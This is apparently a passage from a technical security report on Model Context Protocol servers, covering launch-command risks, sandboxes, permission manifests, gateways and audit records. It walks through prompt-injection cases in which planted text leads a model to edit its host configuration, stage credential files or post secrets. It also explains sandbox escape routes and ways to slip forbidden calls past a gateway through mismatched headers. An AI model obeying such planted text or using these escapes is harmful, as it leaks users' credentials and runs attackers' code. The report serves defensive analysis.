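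Some of the evidence for individual bugs is indirect. For example, a server called `epwforge` had a tool that fetched any address. When the researcher gave it the address of the cloud metadata service, the tool took 11.9 seconds to reply, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. The paper concludes that the server could reach the service and that its credentials were therefore accessible. However, a long delay can also mean that the connection timed out. The researcher did not retrieve a response from the service, which was the responsible choice but leaves the question open. Accepting any address was still a defect, and the maintainer limited the tool to approved domains.

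The paper also treats the rapid disappearance of servers as a sign of poor practice. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. But the paper lists innocent explanations, such as automated tests, preview versions and developers' laptops going offline, so a server's lifetime is weak evidence of how carefully it was built. If carelessness caused the disappearances, one would also expect servers rated critical to disappear more often than the rest, yet only 9 of 41 (22%) were gone after three days.

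The sample is also limited to public servers that respond over HTTP. A search by the company Censys in May 2026 found about 21,000 public MCP endpoints, so the 640 confirmed servers are around 3% of that number. The scan could not reach local servers, which, according to the paper, may be the majority.

### The dispute over launching local servers

A local server's security also depends on who chooses the command that starts it. On 15 April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that the official MCP development kits have a critical design flaw because they run whatever launch command they receive.

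The company's researchers started with GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users add their own local MCP server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they could enter any operating-system command. If the command didn't start an MCP server, the user saw an error, but the command had already run. The researchers traced this behaviour to the official kit.

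OX Security estimates that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. Download counts include repeats, and a program that uses the kit is at risk only if an untrusted person can influence the launch command, so these estimates are much weaker evidence than the company's demonstrations. Its researchers ran commands on six live services, and the company lists ten affected products.

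Anthropic replied that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning the change to the host's configuration file. It called the behaviour expected and left developers to check the input. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that LangChain and Microsoft took the same view. They argued that the protocol should not restrict what developers can run, that application authors should validate input and that users should open only projects they trust.

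Anthropic no longer owned the protocol by then, but the maintainers take a similar position. In their meeting notes of 31 March, quoted by Cantina, they equate the stdio transport with "arbitrary local binary execution". The protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it, and that the transport "is not a sandbox".

The two arguments fit different situations, depending on who supplies the command.

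| Who supplies the command | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's owner | The developer starts the file server | Running the command is the purpose of the feature |
| A visitor to a web application | An outsider adds a "server" to a hosted service | The visitor gains control of a machine that belongs to someone else |
| A model following planted text | A web page gets an assistant to edit its own configuration | Safety depends on whether the host asks the user first |

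Anthropic's argument fits the first case. The developer can already run any program on the machine, so a kit that runs the chosen command gives them no new power. The user still has to know what they are approving, so for one-click installation the Model Context Protocol guidance requires hosts to show the complete command, warn that it runs code on the machine and wait for explicit approval. An ordinary command can still launch a malicious package. OX Security got a harmless test package into 9 of the 11 server directories it tried, and restricting which programs the kit can launch would not have stopped users from installing it.

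The argument does not fit web applications. OX Security describes LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, which gave a session token to anyone who asked. A stranger could use the token to add a local server, and LangFlow would run the server's launch command on its own machine. The researchers found more than 915 publicly accessible copies. Asking the user for permission does not protect the machine's owner here, because the user is the attacker.

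Letta, a platform for building AI agents, had a less obvious flaw. Its settings page offered only remote servers, but the software behind the page also accepted launch commands for local ones. The researchers logged in, altered the request their browser sent, and ran a command on Letta's production machines.

OX Security is right that these are serious vulnerabilities, but the kit isn't necessarily at fault. Most programming languages have a function for starting other programs, and developers are responsible for keeping strangers' text out of it. OX Security's better point is that the mistake is easy to make, because the kit's setting for a local server looks like a description of a connection and developers may not realise that it runs a command immediately. A hosted application can avoid the problem by accepting only remote servers or by letting visitors choose from a list of complete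 commands written by its operator.

The third case tests Anthropic's claim about permission most directly. OX Security showed that a malicious web page could plant an instruction for Windsurf, an AI code editor:

1. The user visits the page and copies a prompt that looks harmless.
2. When Windsurf's model reads the page, the site gives it different text, which contains the hidden instruction.
3. The model adds a new local server to Windsurf's configuration file without showing the user the change.
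4. Windsurf immediately runs the command in the new entry.

OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user first has to visit the page and copy the prompt. No one approved the change to the file, so Anthropic's defence fails here. OX Security also considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but says that attacks on them require some action by the user. For those hosts, the defence depends on whether the user sees and reads the actual command. The most direct fix is for the host to require the user's approval before the model can change the list of servers.

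Among other changes to the kits, OX Security proposed letting developers define the allowed commands in advance. This works if the list contains complete commands, including arguments, but a list of program names is not enough. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. The researchers bypassed these checks with an option that made one of the allowed programs run any command. OX Security cites this as evidence that applications can't solve the problem with their own filters, but a similar filter in the official kits would have the same weakness.

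Another proposal was a setting that developers must turn on before the kit will run arbitrary commands. This would warn developers who did not know about the risk and make the dangerous code easier to find in a review. Developers would have to install the new version and could turn the setting on out of habit, so it would not protect every application at once, as OX Security claims its proposed changes would. But it would take little work and would still let users run their own local servers. The maintainers could add it without accepting OX Security's view that the current behaviour is a vulnerability.

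## Sandboxes and permission manifests

A sandbox can limit a running local server from outside the server's code. It is a restricted environment in which the operating system, or another layer beneath the program, blocks any access that a policy does not allow. This protection does not depend on the server's own checks, the model's judgement or the tool's description. If the developer runs the text formatter in a sandbox that blocks access to the home directory, the formatter cannot read the credentials there, even if its author wrote it to do so.

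The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients run local servers in a sandbox with few privileges and let users grant more, such as access to a particular folder.

A bug in Anthropic's Git server shows what a sandbox adds. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, describe the attack:

1. Planted text leads the model to call `git_add`, the tool that prepares files for saving, with the path of a credentials file outside the repository.
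2. The server does not check the path and copies the file's contents into Git's database.
3. The model calls another tool to show the prepared changes, and the reply contains the credentials.

The researchers ran the faulty version with fake credentials in a sandbox that allowed access only to the repository and the software the server needed. This policy could be set without knowing about the bug. The operating system blocked the read in step 2, while ordinary use of the tools still worked.

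Huang, Tang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases in which a tool could reach files outside its limits, including 38 in which the attack got past a check in the server's own code. They conclude that sandboxes enforce such limits reliably. But they counted a case only if the sandbox stopped the attack and left normal use intact, so the 150 cases do not show how often sandboxes fail.

### Four kinds of sandbox

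An operating-system sandbox runs the server as an ordinary process, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the server's requests for files and network connections against a policy. A container gives the server its own view of files, processes and the network, but still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs the server on a simulated computer with its own kernel.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can use only the functions that its runtime provides, so it cannot open a file or a network connection directly. Microsoft's Wassette runs MCP tools as WebAssembly programs.

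| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine | WebAssembly runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Lists of allowed and denied paths | Folders mounted into the container | Folders shared with the machine | Folders the runtime opens |
| Network | A proxy or kernel rules | Firewall rules | Firewall rules or a virtual network | Connections the runtime provides |
| Other processes | The policy hides or blocks them | The server sees those in its container | The server sees those in its machine | The server sees none |
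| Secrets | The policy must block files and remove variables | The user passes in chosen variables | The user copies in chosen secrets | The runtime passes in chosen values |
| Possible escape | A kernel bug, or a writable file that another program later runs | A kernel bug, or access to Docker's control socket | A bug in the virtualisation software, or an over-broad shared folder | A bug in the runtime, or an over-broad function |

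Containers are more exposed to kernel bugs than virtual machines because they share the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes avoid sharing it by running each sandbox in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel (the-gigi, 2026, *cc deep dive 12 lock him up*). According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses operating-system sandboxes for Claude Code and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork. The Claude website uses gVisor, which handles many of a program's requests itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel.

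A WebAssembly program starts with very little access to the host system, but developers usually have to adapt a server and compile it to WebAssembly. A container can run most existing servers unchanged.

For the developer's formatter, the sandbox's policy probably matters more than its type. A virtual machine that shares the whole home directory would leave the credentials as exposed as before.

### Anthropic's sandbox and its gaps

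According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in its coding assistant, Claude Code, applies to the shell commands the model runs and is off by default. It does not cover MCP servers, and local ones run with the user's full access. A developer who turns the sandbox on could easily assume that it also confines the formatter.

The developer can confine the servers too by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the open-source package behind the built-in sandbox. The runtime can also confine a single server. Documentation from gradion-ai shows how to do this with the MCP file server, by having the host launch the runtime instead of launching the server directly. An example policy in the documentation lists folders a program may write to, a file it may not read and one domain it may contact.

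By default, a shell command that Claude Code runs in its sandbox can write only to the working folder and a few others, and it starts with no approved network domains. But it can read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks them.

Allowing reads by default is riskier for an MCP server, because the server can send data out without a network connection. A formatting server could read a login key and return it to the host in the tidied text. Instructions in the same reply might then lead the model to post the key through an issue tracker. A policy for an MCP server should therefore limit reading as well.

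A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the network limits by comparing the name of each requested host with the approved list. By default, the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one. Approving a broad domain such as GitHub's also gives a program somewhere to upload stolen files. Willison mentions that Anthropic had missed a way to leak data through the file interface of its own API.

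A program can escape its sandbox if it is allowed to edit certain files. For example, a program that could edit the project's `.mcp.json` file could add a new MCP server, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox therefore blocks writes to this file and to others that programs run automatically, even inside the working folder. Access to Docker's control socket is just as dangerous, because a program can use it to take control of the host machine.

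Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop. If a command fails in the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve the rerun unless an existing rule allows the command. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks.

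Before version 0.0.16, a serious bug kept the runtime from properly enforcing network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. A developer who gave the formatter an empty list because it needs no network could have left its connections open. Trying to reach a blocked address from inside the sandbox would reveal an error like this.

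Secrets must be handled separately because a program may need a credential to do its work. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real token. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token only in requests to approved hosts, so the command can use the credential without holding it. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, and that option is still experimental.

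### Permission manifests

A sandbox needs a policy for each server, but users rarely know which files and network addresses a server requires. A permission manifest is a file that lists them in a standard form, so that a runtime can limit the server to them.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies permission manifests to MCP servers. It follows the Android model, in which each app declares the permissions it needs. An AgentBound manifest contains a short description of the server and a set of general capabilities from a fixed list, such as reading files, running commands or making outgoing connections. A capability here is a permission, because the runtime blocks any that the manifest omits.

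To start a server, AgentBound proceeds as follows:

1. The host reads the manifest.
2. The user turns the general capabilities into specific permissions, for example by choosing a folder or approving a network address.
3. AgentBound creates a Docker container with only the approved folders and environment variables.
4. It installs the server's package in the container and looks up the numerical addresses of the approved hosts.
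5. It sets a firewall to block all other outgoing connections and starts the server.

If the host tries to grant something that the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops.

Step 4 leaves a gap because packages can run code while they install. A malicious package could use the open connection to upload files from an approved folder before the firewall is in place. The firewall also cannot distinguish between websites that share an IP address, as many do on large hosting networks.

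### How accurate generated manifests are

Few servers come with a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. GPT-5 mini produced five drafts from each server's code and documentation, and GPT-5 merged the drafts into one manifest. The total cost was $99.25, including a second set of manifests that used Android's own permissions.

The paper reports an accuracy of 80.9%, based on only 21 verdicts. The maintainers of 96 servers were sent manifests, but 71 did not answer and four were still discussing the manifest. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted it. None of the maintainers named a missing capability, which the paper counts as finding 100% of the required ones.

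A second check contradicts the 100% figure. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions were identical for 28 servers. The other 20 servers had 29 differences in total, and in 23 of these the generated manifest lacked a capability that the handwritten one included.

The researchers also express this result as 96.4% agreement (787 of 816 individual decisions). But most of these decisions were easy, because the comparison covered 17 capabilities per server, including rare ones such as using a camera, and a typical server needed about three. An empty manifest would therefore have scored roughly 80%.

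If a manifest lacks a capability the server needs, the server fails and the user notices. An unnecessary capability is harder to notice because everything still works, and the server keeps authority it does not need. Only six of the 29 differences were unnecessary capabilities, so the generator erred mostly on the safer side.

### Attacks stopped and missed

Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBound on a server they had written to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it could still read the key but not send it, and with file access blocked, it could not read the key at all.

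AgentBound was tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight and failed in five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of them.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A maps server switches to an attacker's address while running | Stopped, because the address is not on the list |
| A weather server does the same | Stopped, for the same reason |
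| A time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Not stopped, because the payment uses another server's permitted connection |
| A caller inserts commands into a messaging server's database query | Not stopped, because the server needs the database |

The tests show that AgentBound can enforce a good manifest, but the manifests tested were probably better than users could expect. For the four servers in the table, the researchers used manifests generated from the harmless originals. For the other ten, they wrote the manifests by hand during testing. If a server's code is already malicious when its manifest is generated, the generator might list the attacker's address as one the server needs.

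AgentBound slowed servers only slightly. It added between 89 and 321 milliseconds to a server's startup time on a Mac, and between 181 and 433 milliseconds on a Linux machine. Typical operations, such as reading a file, took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. These figures exclude package installation time. A host usually starts a server once per session, so users would hardly notice the startup delay.

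### What existing servers use

Two measurements give an idea of what manifests would have to allow. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched the source code of 2,562 servers for sensitive operations. The other measurement comes from the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated.

| Operation | Li and colleagues, 2,562 servers | Bühler and colleagues, 296 popular servers |
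|---|---|---|
| Network access | 56% | 83% make outgoing connections |
| File access | 24% | 74% read, 49% write |
| System access | 48% use processes, settings or similar resources | 80% read environment variables |
| Direct memory access | 1% | – |

Both teams obtained these figures without running the servers, so the figures reflect only what the code appears to do. They also do not show that the operations are excessive, since a file server has to read files and many servers take their settings from environment variables.

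The data from Li and colleagues does not support their conclusion that less popular servers tend to contain more dangerous operations. They report 1,837 sensitive calls in servers with at most ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), far more than in any other group. But the group totals add up to 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so they must be counts of servers, not calls. The shares of servers with file access and with system access both rise with popularity. The share with network access falls from 59% in the least popular group to 47% in the group with 101 to 1,000 stars, then rises to 68% in the next group.

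| GitHub stars | Servers | File access | System access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 20% | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 24% | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 52% | 68% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 62% | 91% |

Popular servers may simply be larger programs with more functions. This would also help explain why Bühler and colleagues, who studied only popular servers, found more file access. A host therefore cannot treat popularity as a sign that a server needs few permissions.

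A server's apparent purpose is not a reliable guide to the permissions it needs. Huang, Tang and colleagues found signs of file access in 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) that their classifier had not labelled as file servers. They treat this only as a reason to look more closely, because such access can be legitimate, as when a note-taking server saves its notes.

### A manifest for the file server

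The developer's file server needs to read and write in one folder. It needs no network access, because it communicates with the host through standard input and output. This illustrative manifest uses AgentBound's names for the general capabilities and adds the specific permissions that the developer would approve:

```json
{
  "description": "Reads and edits files in one project folder",
  "capabilities": [
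    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ],
  "folders": { "/home/dev/app": "read-write" },
  "hosts": [],
  "environment": []
}
```

A runtime could enforce it with a container that holds the project folder, the server's own software and nothing else. Three attacks test it.

In a path escape, the server's faulty path check, described earlier, accepts a request for `/home/dev/app-secrets/key.txt`. The manifest stops the attack because that folder does not exist inside the container. A symbolic link to the key would also fail, because the key is not in the container either.

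Suppose a malicious update makes the server try to send every project file to its author. The manifest lists no allowed network addresses, so the firewall blocks the connection. The server can still read the files, but it can't send them directly to anyone except the MCP host.

The manifest does not stop the attack through issue 214, in which the model reads `deploy.env` through the file server and posts its contents in a public comment. The manifest allows the read because the file is in the project folder. The host, not the file server, then sends the text to the tracker over a connection the developer has approved.

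A manifest for the issue tracker would not help either, because posting comments is one of the tracker's purposes. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found the same limit in permissions for individual calls, which cannot inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. Stopping the leak requires a rule based on where the text came from, such as one that uses the data-flow labels discussed earlier.

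The developer could also keep `deploy.env` out of the container. This would protect the password, but the assistant could no longer help with deployment settings. The rest of the private code would remain open to the same attack.

Another weakness of the manifest is that it lets the server write anywhere in the project. A malicious file server could add a command to a build script, which the developer would later run outside the sandbox. It could also edit a configuration file that lists the servers the host should start. The runtime should make such files read-only, as Anthropic's sandbox does, but it cannot protect every script without blocking edits the assistant needs to make. The developer still has to review changes to code before running it.

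### Who writes the policy

A server's author knows best what the server needs, but has an incentive to ask for too much, because users complain about missing permissions and usually don't notice unnecessary ones. A malicious author can also request broad access and give a plausible reason for it. The manifest still helps if someone reads it, because they can ask why a text formatter needs network access.

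Servers also tend to accumulate permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep the old ones when those features are removed. A host could compare the old and new manifests after each update and ask the user only about additions, much as SchemaCaps does for tool schemas.

Some manifests grant too much because their permission categories are too broad. One maintainer told Bühler and colleagues that permission to read environment variables should cover only the variables the server uses. AgentBound handles this by asking the user for the specific variables later. Permission to run commands is harder to narrow. For example, some servers control an Android phone through a command-line tool. Their manifests would list permission to run commands, but a user could not tell from that entry that the server can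 make phone calls.

Tools in the same server also share a policy. If the file server had one tool for reading the manual and another for editing code, its process would need access to both the manual and the code. Huang, Tang and colleagues propose that each server's tool list specify the files each tool needs, so clients can show these limits before approval and enforce them. To enforce different limits for each tool, however, the runtime would need to run the tools in separate processes or change permissions between calls.

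Someone other than the server's author can write the policy, but they need a reliable source for what it should allow. A policy generated from the code reflects what the server does, which may differ from what it should do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool that reads the code and also runs servers in a container to monitor their behaviour. This can reveal operations that are hard to find in the code, but a malicious server might do nothing harmful until the test is over.

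A company's administrators can write one policy for everyone, but they also have to control who can change it. Claude Code normally combines lists of allowed folders and domains from several settings files, so an employee can add to the company's list. Some settings in a project's repository can also loosen the sandbox. Anthropic provides locks that give the company's settings priority, but administrators have to turn them on.

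The most practical approach for the developer is to start with the author's manifest, remove any permission the server does not obviously need, and see whether the server still works. The formatter should work without access to files, the network or credentials. If it fails, the developer knows it depends on access a formatter should not need, and knows this before giving it any text.

### Remote servers

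None of this lets the developer confine the issue-tracker server, because it runs on somebody else's machine. The developer's operating system handles only the connection to it and cannot restrict which files the server opens or which addresses it contacts. The server's operator could publish a manifest, but the developer could not check that anything enforces it.

The operator can sandbox the server, and has good reason to. If an outsider exploits a bug in it, a container with few privileges reduces the harm they can do to the operator's network and other customers. This also protects the developer, but only as long as the operator is honest and competent.

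Many local servers depend on remote services. Of the popular servers that Bühler and colleagues studied, 83% needed outgoing connections. A sandbox can limit such a server to one approved service, but it cannot control what that service does with the data. The developer can still decide which data the host sends to a remote server, which calls the host permits and which credentials the server receives.

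## Gateways, policy checks and audit records

The developer's sandbox has no effect on the remote issue-tracker server, but the developer's company can route each call to that server through a gateway, an intermediary between clients and servers that can inspect, refuse and record calls. A gateway applies the same rules to every employee, whichever host they use. However, it can act only on messages that pass through it, so it cannot stop a local server from opening a file or contacting an outside address.

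### How a gateway decides on a call

Suppose the company requires all traffic to remote servers to go through its gateway. When the model calls a tool, the gateway takes these steps:

1. It verifies the access token, which identifies the user and the client. If the coding assistant and a support bot have separate client IDs, the gateway can tell which of them is acting for the developer.
2. It identifies the server by the address it will connect to, not by the name the server gives itself.
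3. It reads the tool's name and arguments.
4. It looks for a rule that covers this combination.
5. It forwards the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.
6. It records the decision and, later, the result.

A gateway may also hold the tokens for the servers behind it. This keeps the tokens off employees' machines, but anyone who takes over the gateway gets all of them.

Before the July 2026 revision, a gateway could check the user when a session began and then rely on the session identifier. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that removing sessions forces gateways to inspect every call. A well-designed gateway already had to do this, because the opening handshake did not show which tools the model would call later. The change also makes inspection easier. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that any policy engine can now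 evaluate a request without sharing memory with other engines, because each request is self-describing.

### A rule for the issue tracker

The developer wants the assistant to read issues in one project, `app`, and to post comments there when asked. Suppose the server's tools all take a `project` argument, and the company is choosing between two rules:

- **Names only.** Allow `read_issue`, ask before `post_comment` and refuse every other tool.
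- **Names and arguments.** Do the same, but refuse any call in which `project` is not exactly `app`.

| Call | Names only | Names and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` in `app` | Allow | Allow |
| `read_issue` in `payroll`, a private project | Allow | Refuse |
| `read_issue` with no project given | Allow | Refuse |
| `post_comment` in `app` | Ask | Ask |
| `post_comment` in `payroll` | Ask | Refuse |
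| `export_project` in `app` | Refuse | Refuse |

The rule on names lets the model read every private project that the tracker token gives access to, because the model reads them all with the same tool. The model needed exactly this kind of access in the GitHub demonstration. The stricter rule also blocks a call that doesn't specify a project, because the server might then search all of them.

A rule on arguments works only if the gateway and the server interpret the arguments in the same way. If the server also had a search tool that accepted free text, a query could name `payroll` in the search string, and the gateway would have to parse the tracker's query language to detect this. The company could instead leave that tool off the list.

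Neither rule reliably stops the leak of `deploy.env`. The stranger's instruction leads to a comment in `app`, which both rules permit if the developer approves. Because the file server is local, the assistant's read of the file does not pass through the gateway, so the gateway's approval prompt cannot show where the text came from. To stop the leak, the developer has to recognise the password in the comment.

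### Decisions made on headers

A gateway normally has to parse the JSON body of each request to read a tool's name and arguments. Since July 2026, clients that use HTTP must also copy some of this information into headers, the short labelled lines before the body. `Mcp-Method` gives the method, such as `tools/call`, and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool or prompt's name, or the resource's address.

Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), the proposal behind this change, explains that load balancers previously had to decrypt each request and parse its whole body. With the headers, they no longer have to parse the body, but they must still decrypt the request because HTTPS encrypts headers too.

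The copies create a new risk, because a hostile client can make them disagree with the body:

1. An attacker with a valid token sends a request whose header names `read_issue` and whose body names `export_project`.
2. The gateway reads only the header, finds that `read_issue` is allowed and forwards the request.
3. The server reads only the body and exports the project.

The Model Context Protocol requires any server that processes the body of a request to compare it with the request's headers. If they differ, or if a required header is missing, the server must refuse the request with a `HeaderMismatch` error. The error's code is -32020, though the original proposal used -32001.

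This check protects against hostile clients but not against a misdirected model. An honest client copies the headers from the body, so the two match even when the model is following a stranger's instruction.

The gateway's decision is therefore only as reliable as the server's check, and servers that follow older revisions do not make the comparison. The specification recommends that gateways relying on these headers also read the protocol version header and refuse requests whose version is missing or too old. But the client writes that header too, and a server from before June 2025 may ignore it because the header did not exist yet. An operator can test whether a server makes the comparison by sending it a harmless request with mismatched names.

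Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* recommends that a gateway use the header alone to refuse a call, but parse the body before allowing a sensitive one. This is sensible because a false header then cannot get a forbidden call past the gateway. The gateway usually needs the body anyway to apply rules about a call's arguments.

Encoding can also lead the gateway and server to read the same tool name differently. If a tool's name contains characters that headers cannot carry, the client sends it in Base64 between two markers. A hostile client could encode an ordinary name such as `export_project` too. The server may decode the name, find that it matches the body and run the tool, while a gateway that checks only for the plain names of forbidden tools misses it. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them first. A list of permitted tools is also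 safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then refuses any name it does not recognise.

The proposal's main text requires the markers to be lowercase, but one of its test cases requires servers to accept capitals. If a gateway follows one and a server follows the other, they could read the same header differently.

Server authors can also have clients copy individual arguments into headers. If the issue tracker's author marks `project` with `x-mcp-header`, every call carries a header such as `Mcp-Param-Project: app`, and the gateway can check the project without parsing the body. Clients must copy a marked argument, and the server must reject a call that has the value in its body but not in a header. The gateway still depends on the server's author to mark the right argument.

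### Akamai's criticism of the July 2026 revision

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, a company that sells protection for web services, argue that the revision moves security work from the protocol to developers and operators. SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026) dates their analysis to 25 June, a month before the final text. They credit the revision with ending unexpected requests from servers and the theft of protocol sessions. Their objections vary in strength.

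**Injected metadata.** Clients can attach information to a message in its `_meta` field. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could add entries that mark the user as an administrator or as already logged in. If the server trusted them, the attacker could gain administrator rights or reach another customer's data. The risk is real, but the field existed in earlier revisions, and a server that trusted a tool argument in the same way would have the same bug. As with `requestState`, the server should take the user's identity from the verified access token. The header proposal similarly requires servers to check any customer or region named in a header against the authenticated user's permissions.

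**Conflicting headers and bodies.** The researchers describe the mismatch attack but do not mention the rule that servers must reject such requests. The rule is a good defense if servers implement it, but the protocol has no way to make them do so. *Compatibility at a Cost*, a March 2026 study of development kits in several languages, gives some reason to doubt that they will. It concludes that the specification's many optional clauses lead to kits that are easy to misuse.

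The strongest objection is that headers can expose secrets. If a server's author marks an argument that holds an API key, the client must copy the key into a header, where proxies and logging systems can read it. The Model Context Protocol proposal recommends but does not require that authors leave passwords, keys, tokens and personal data unmarked. A gateway can leave these headers out of its logs, but it can't remove them from the request because the server would then reject the request. `Mcp-Name` can also reveal private information, since it may contain the full path of a file.

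**Interactive panels and long tasks.** MCP Apps, an extension to the protocol, lets a server show forms and dashboards inside the host. An attacker might use one user's tool call to store a malicious script that could run when another user opens the panel. The host must confine the panel to limit the script's access to the rest of the application. The script can still display a false login form or steal whatever the panel shows. A second extension, for long-running tasks, lets a client start a resource-intensive job and disconnect, so operators need limits on how much work each user can start.

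The researchers overstate how much the older protocol enforced. They also write that the revision forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1, although authorisation is still optional. Servers already had to check who was calling before the revision. The revision does make server authors responsible for handling state between calls, as described earlier, and some of them will make mistakes.

### SMCP

SMCP (Secure Model Context Protocol) would build the gateway's questions into the protocol itself. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose five components:

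- **A registry.** Every user, agent, server, model and dataset gets a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. An agent's entry includes hashes of its code or model, so that a later change can trigger a new check.
- **Mutual authentication.** Both sides prove their identity before they exchange requests.
- **A security context.** Each request carries the user's identity, the chain of agents acting for that user, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data.
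- **A policy engine.** It compares this context with the tool's own requirements. It can permit the call, deny it, or permit it with obligations such as hiding part of the result.
- **Audit records.** Each decision and result receives a signed entry that refers back to the original request.

In their example, an analyst asks an agent for North American sales in the third quarter of 2025. The request names the analyst and the agent, and lists the risk as medium and the data as internal. The policy engine permits the query on condition that the tool returns only aggregated figures and removes personal details.

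The paper evaluates SMCP with one worked use case and a table that matches 26 risks to parts of the design. It contains no attack tests and no measurements of delay or of how often SMCP refuses legitimate calls. AttestMCP's evaluation did at least include attacks against it, though the published results had inconsistencies.

Some of the table's claims go further than the design supports. According to the table, the policy engine blocks database injection by validating inputs, but the engine does not control how the server builds its queries. The table also lists planted instructions as a risk that SMCP restricts, but in the attack through issue 214, every identity in the security context would be correct. The developer started the task, and the registered assistant acted for the developer. No field records that a stranger's text prompted the comment.

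The risk level does not solve this either, because the agent supplies it in the request. A misdirected agent that classifies its comment as routine could report a low risk. The gateway should set the risk level itself, based on the tool and its arguments.

### Where existing defences sit

Rostamzadeh and colleagues examined which parts of an MCP system existing products protect. In their analysis, MCP-DPT, they sorted 49 attacks into six layers by where a defence could first stop them, and assigned each attack a fallback layer. For a tool that turns malicious after approval, for example, the first layer is the registry and the fallback is the host, because the harmful behaviour may appear only when the tool runs.

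Rostamzadeh and colleagues then judged which of these attacks each of 13 defences could address. The table gives the highest share covered by any single product in each layer, and the share covered by Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway.

| Layer | Best single product | MCP-Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 22% |
| Host | 38% | 38% |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 0% |
| Client | 36% | 9% |
| Server | 50% | 33% |
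| Network transport | 50% | 50% |

MCP-Gateway scores highest in the host and transport layers, where most of the other products do little. It covers none of the registry attacks, so a company would still need to vet servers before connecting them.

The researchers counted an attack as covered if a product's design put it in a position to detect, block or limit the attack. They ran no tests, so these percentages do not measure how many attacks a product stops. The transport layer contains only four attacks, so 50% means two. According to the paper's text, every product except MCP-Gateway scores zero on that layer, but its table gives MCP-Guard and AIM-MCP 25% each.

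The paper's detailed table marks no defence against a few attacks. One is control-flow hijacking, in which a misleading intermediate result changes the order of the model's tool calls, perhaps so that it skips a check. Another is resource overload, in which the attacker gets an agent to make excessive or very resource-intensive calls. A gateway could limit the number of calls per user, so the missing entry for overload may reflect what these products offer more than what is possible.

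### Official guidance

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released guidance on MCP which, according to Kale, warns that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security model. The guidance predates the July revision, which removed sessions, so any advice in it about session identifiers needs to be checked against the current specification.

The MCP project relies partly on existing standards for web security. Its security guidance directs developers to read it alongside the OAuth security recommendations of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, and a checklist on server-side request forgery from OWASP, a software security non-profit. These documents help protect tokens and internal addresses, but they do not cover a model that follows instructions in untrusted text.

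### What an audit record needs

An audit record should let an investigator work out who authorised an action and what they authorised, without relying on anyone's memory. Suppose the gateway had only recorded calls, and the developer had told the host to always allow comments. The record of the comment that leaked the password might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
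| User | The developer, from the verified token | Whose authority did the call use? |
| Client | The coding assistant's client ID | Which application sent it? |
| Server | The address the gateway connected to | Where did it go? |
| Tool definition | `post_comment` and a hash of its full definition | What had the model read about the tool? |
| Arguments | Project `app`, issue 214 and the comment's text | What did the model ask for? |
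| Token scopes | `issues:read`, `comments:write` | What did the token permit? |
| Approval | Standing permission, three weeks old | Did a person see this comment first? |
| Result | Comment created, with its number | Did the call succeed? |
| Trace identifier | A value shared with two other calls | Which task did it belong to? |

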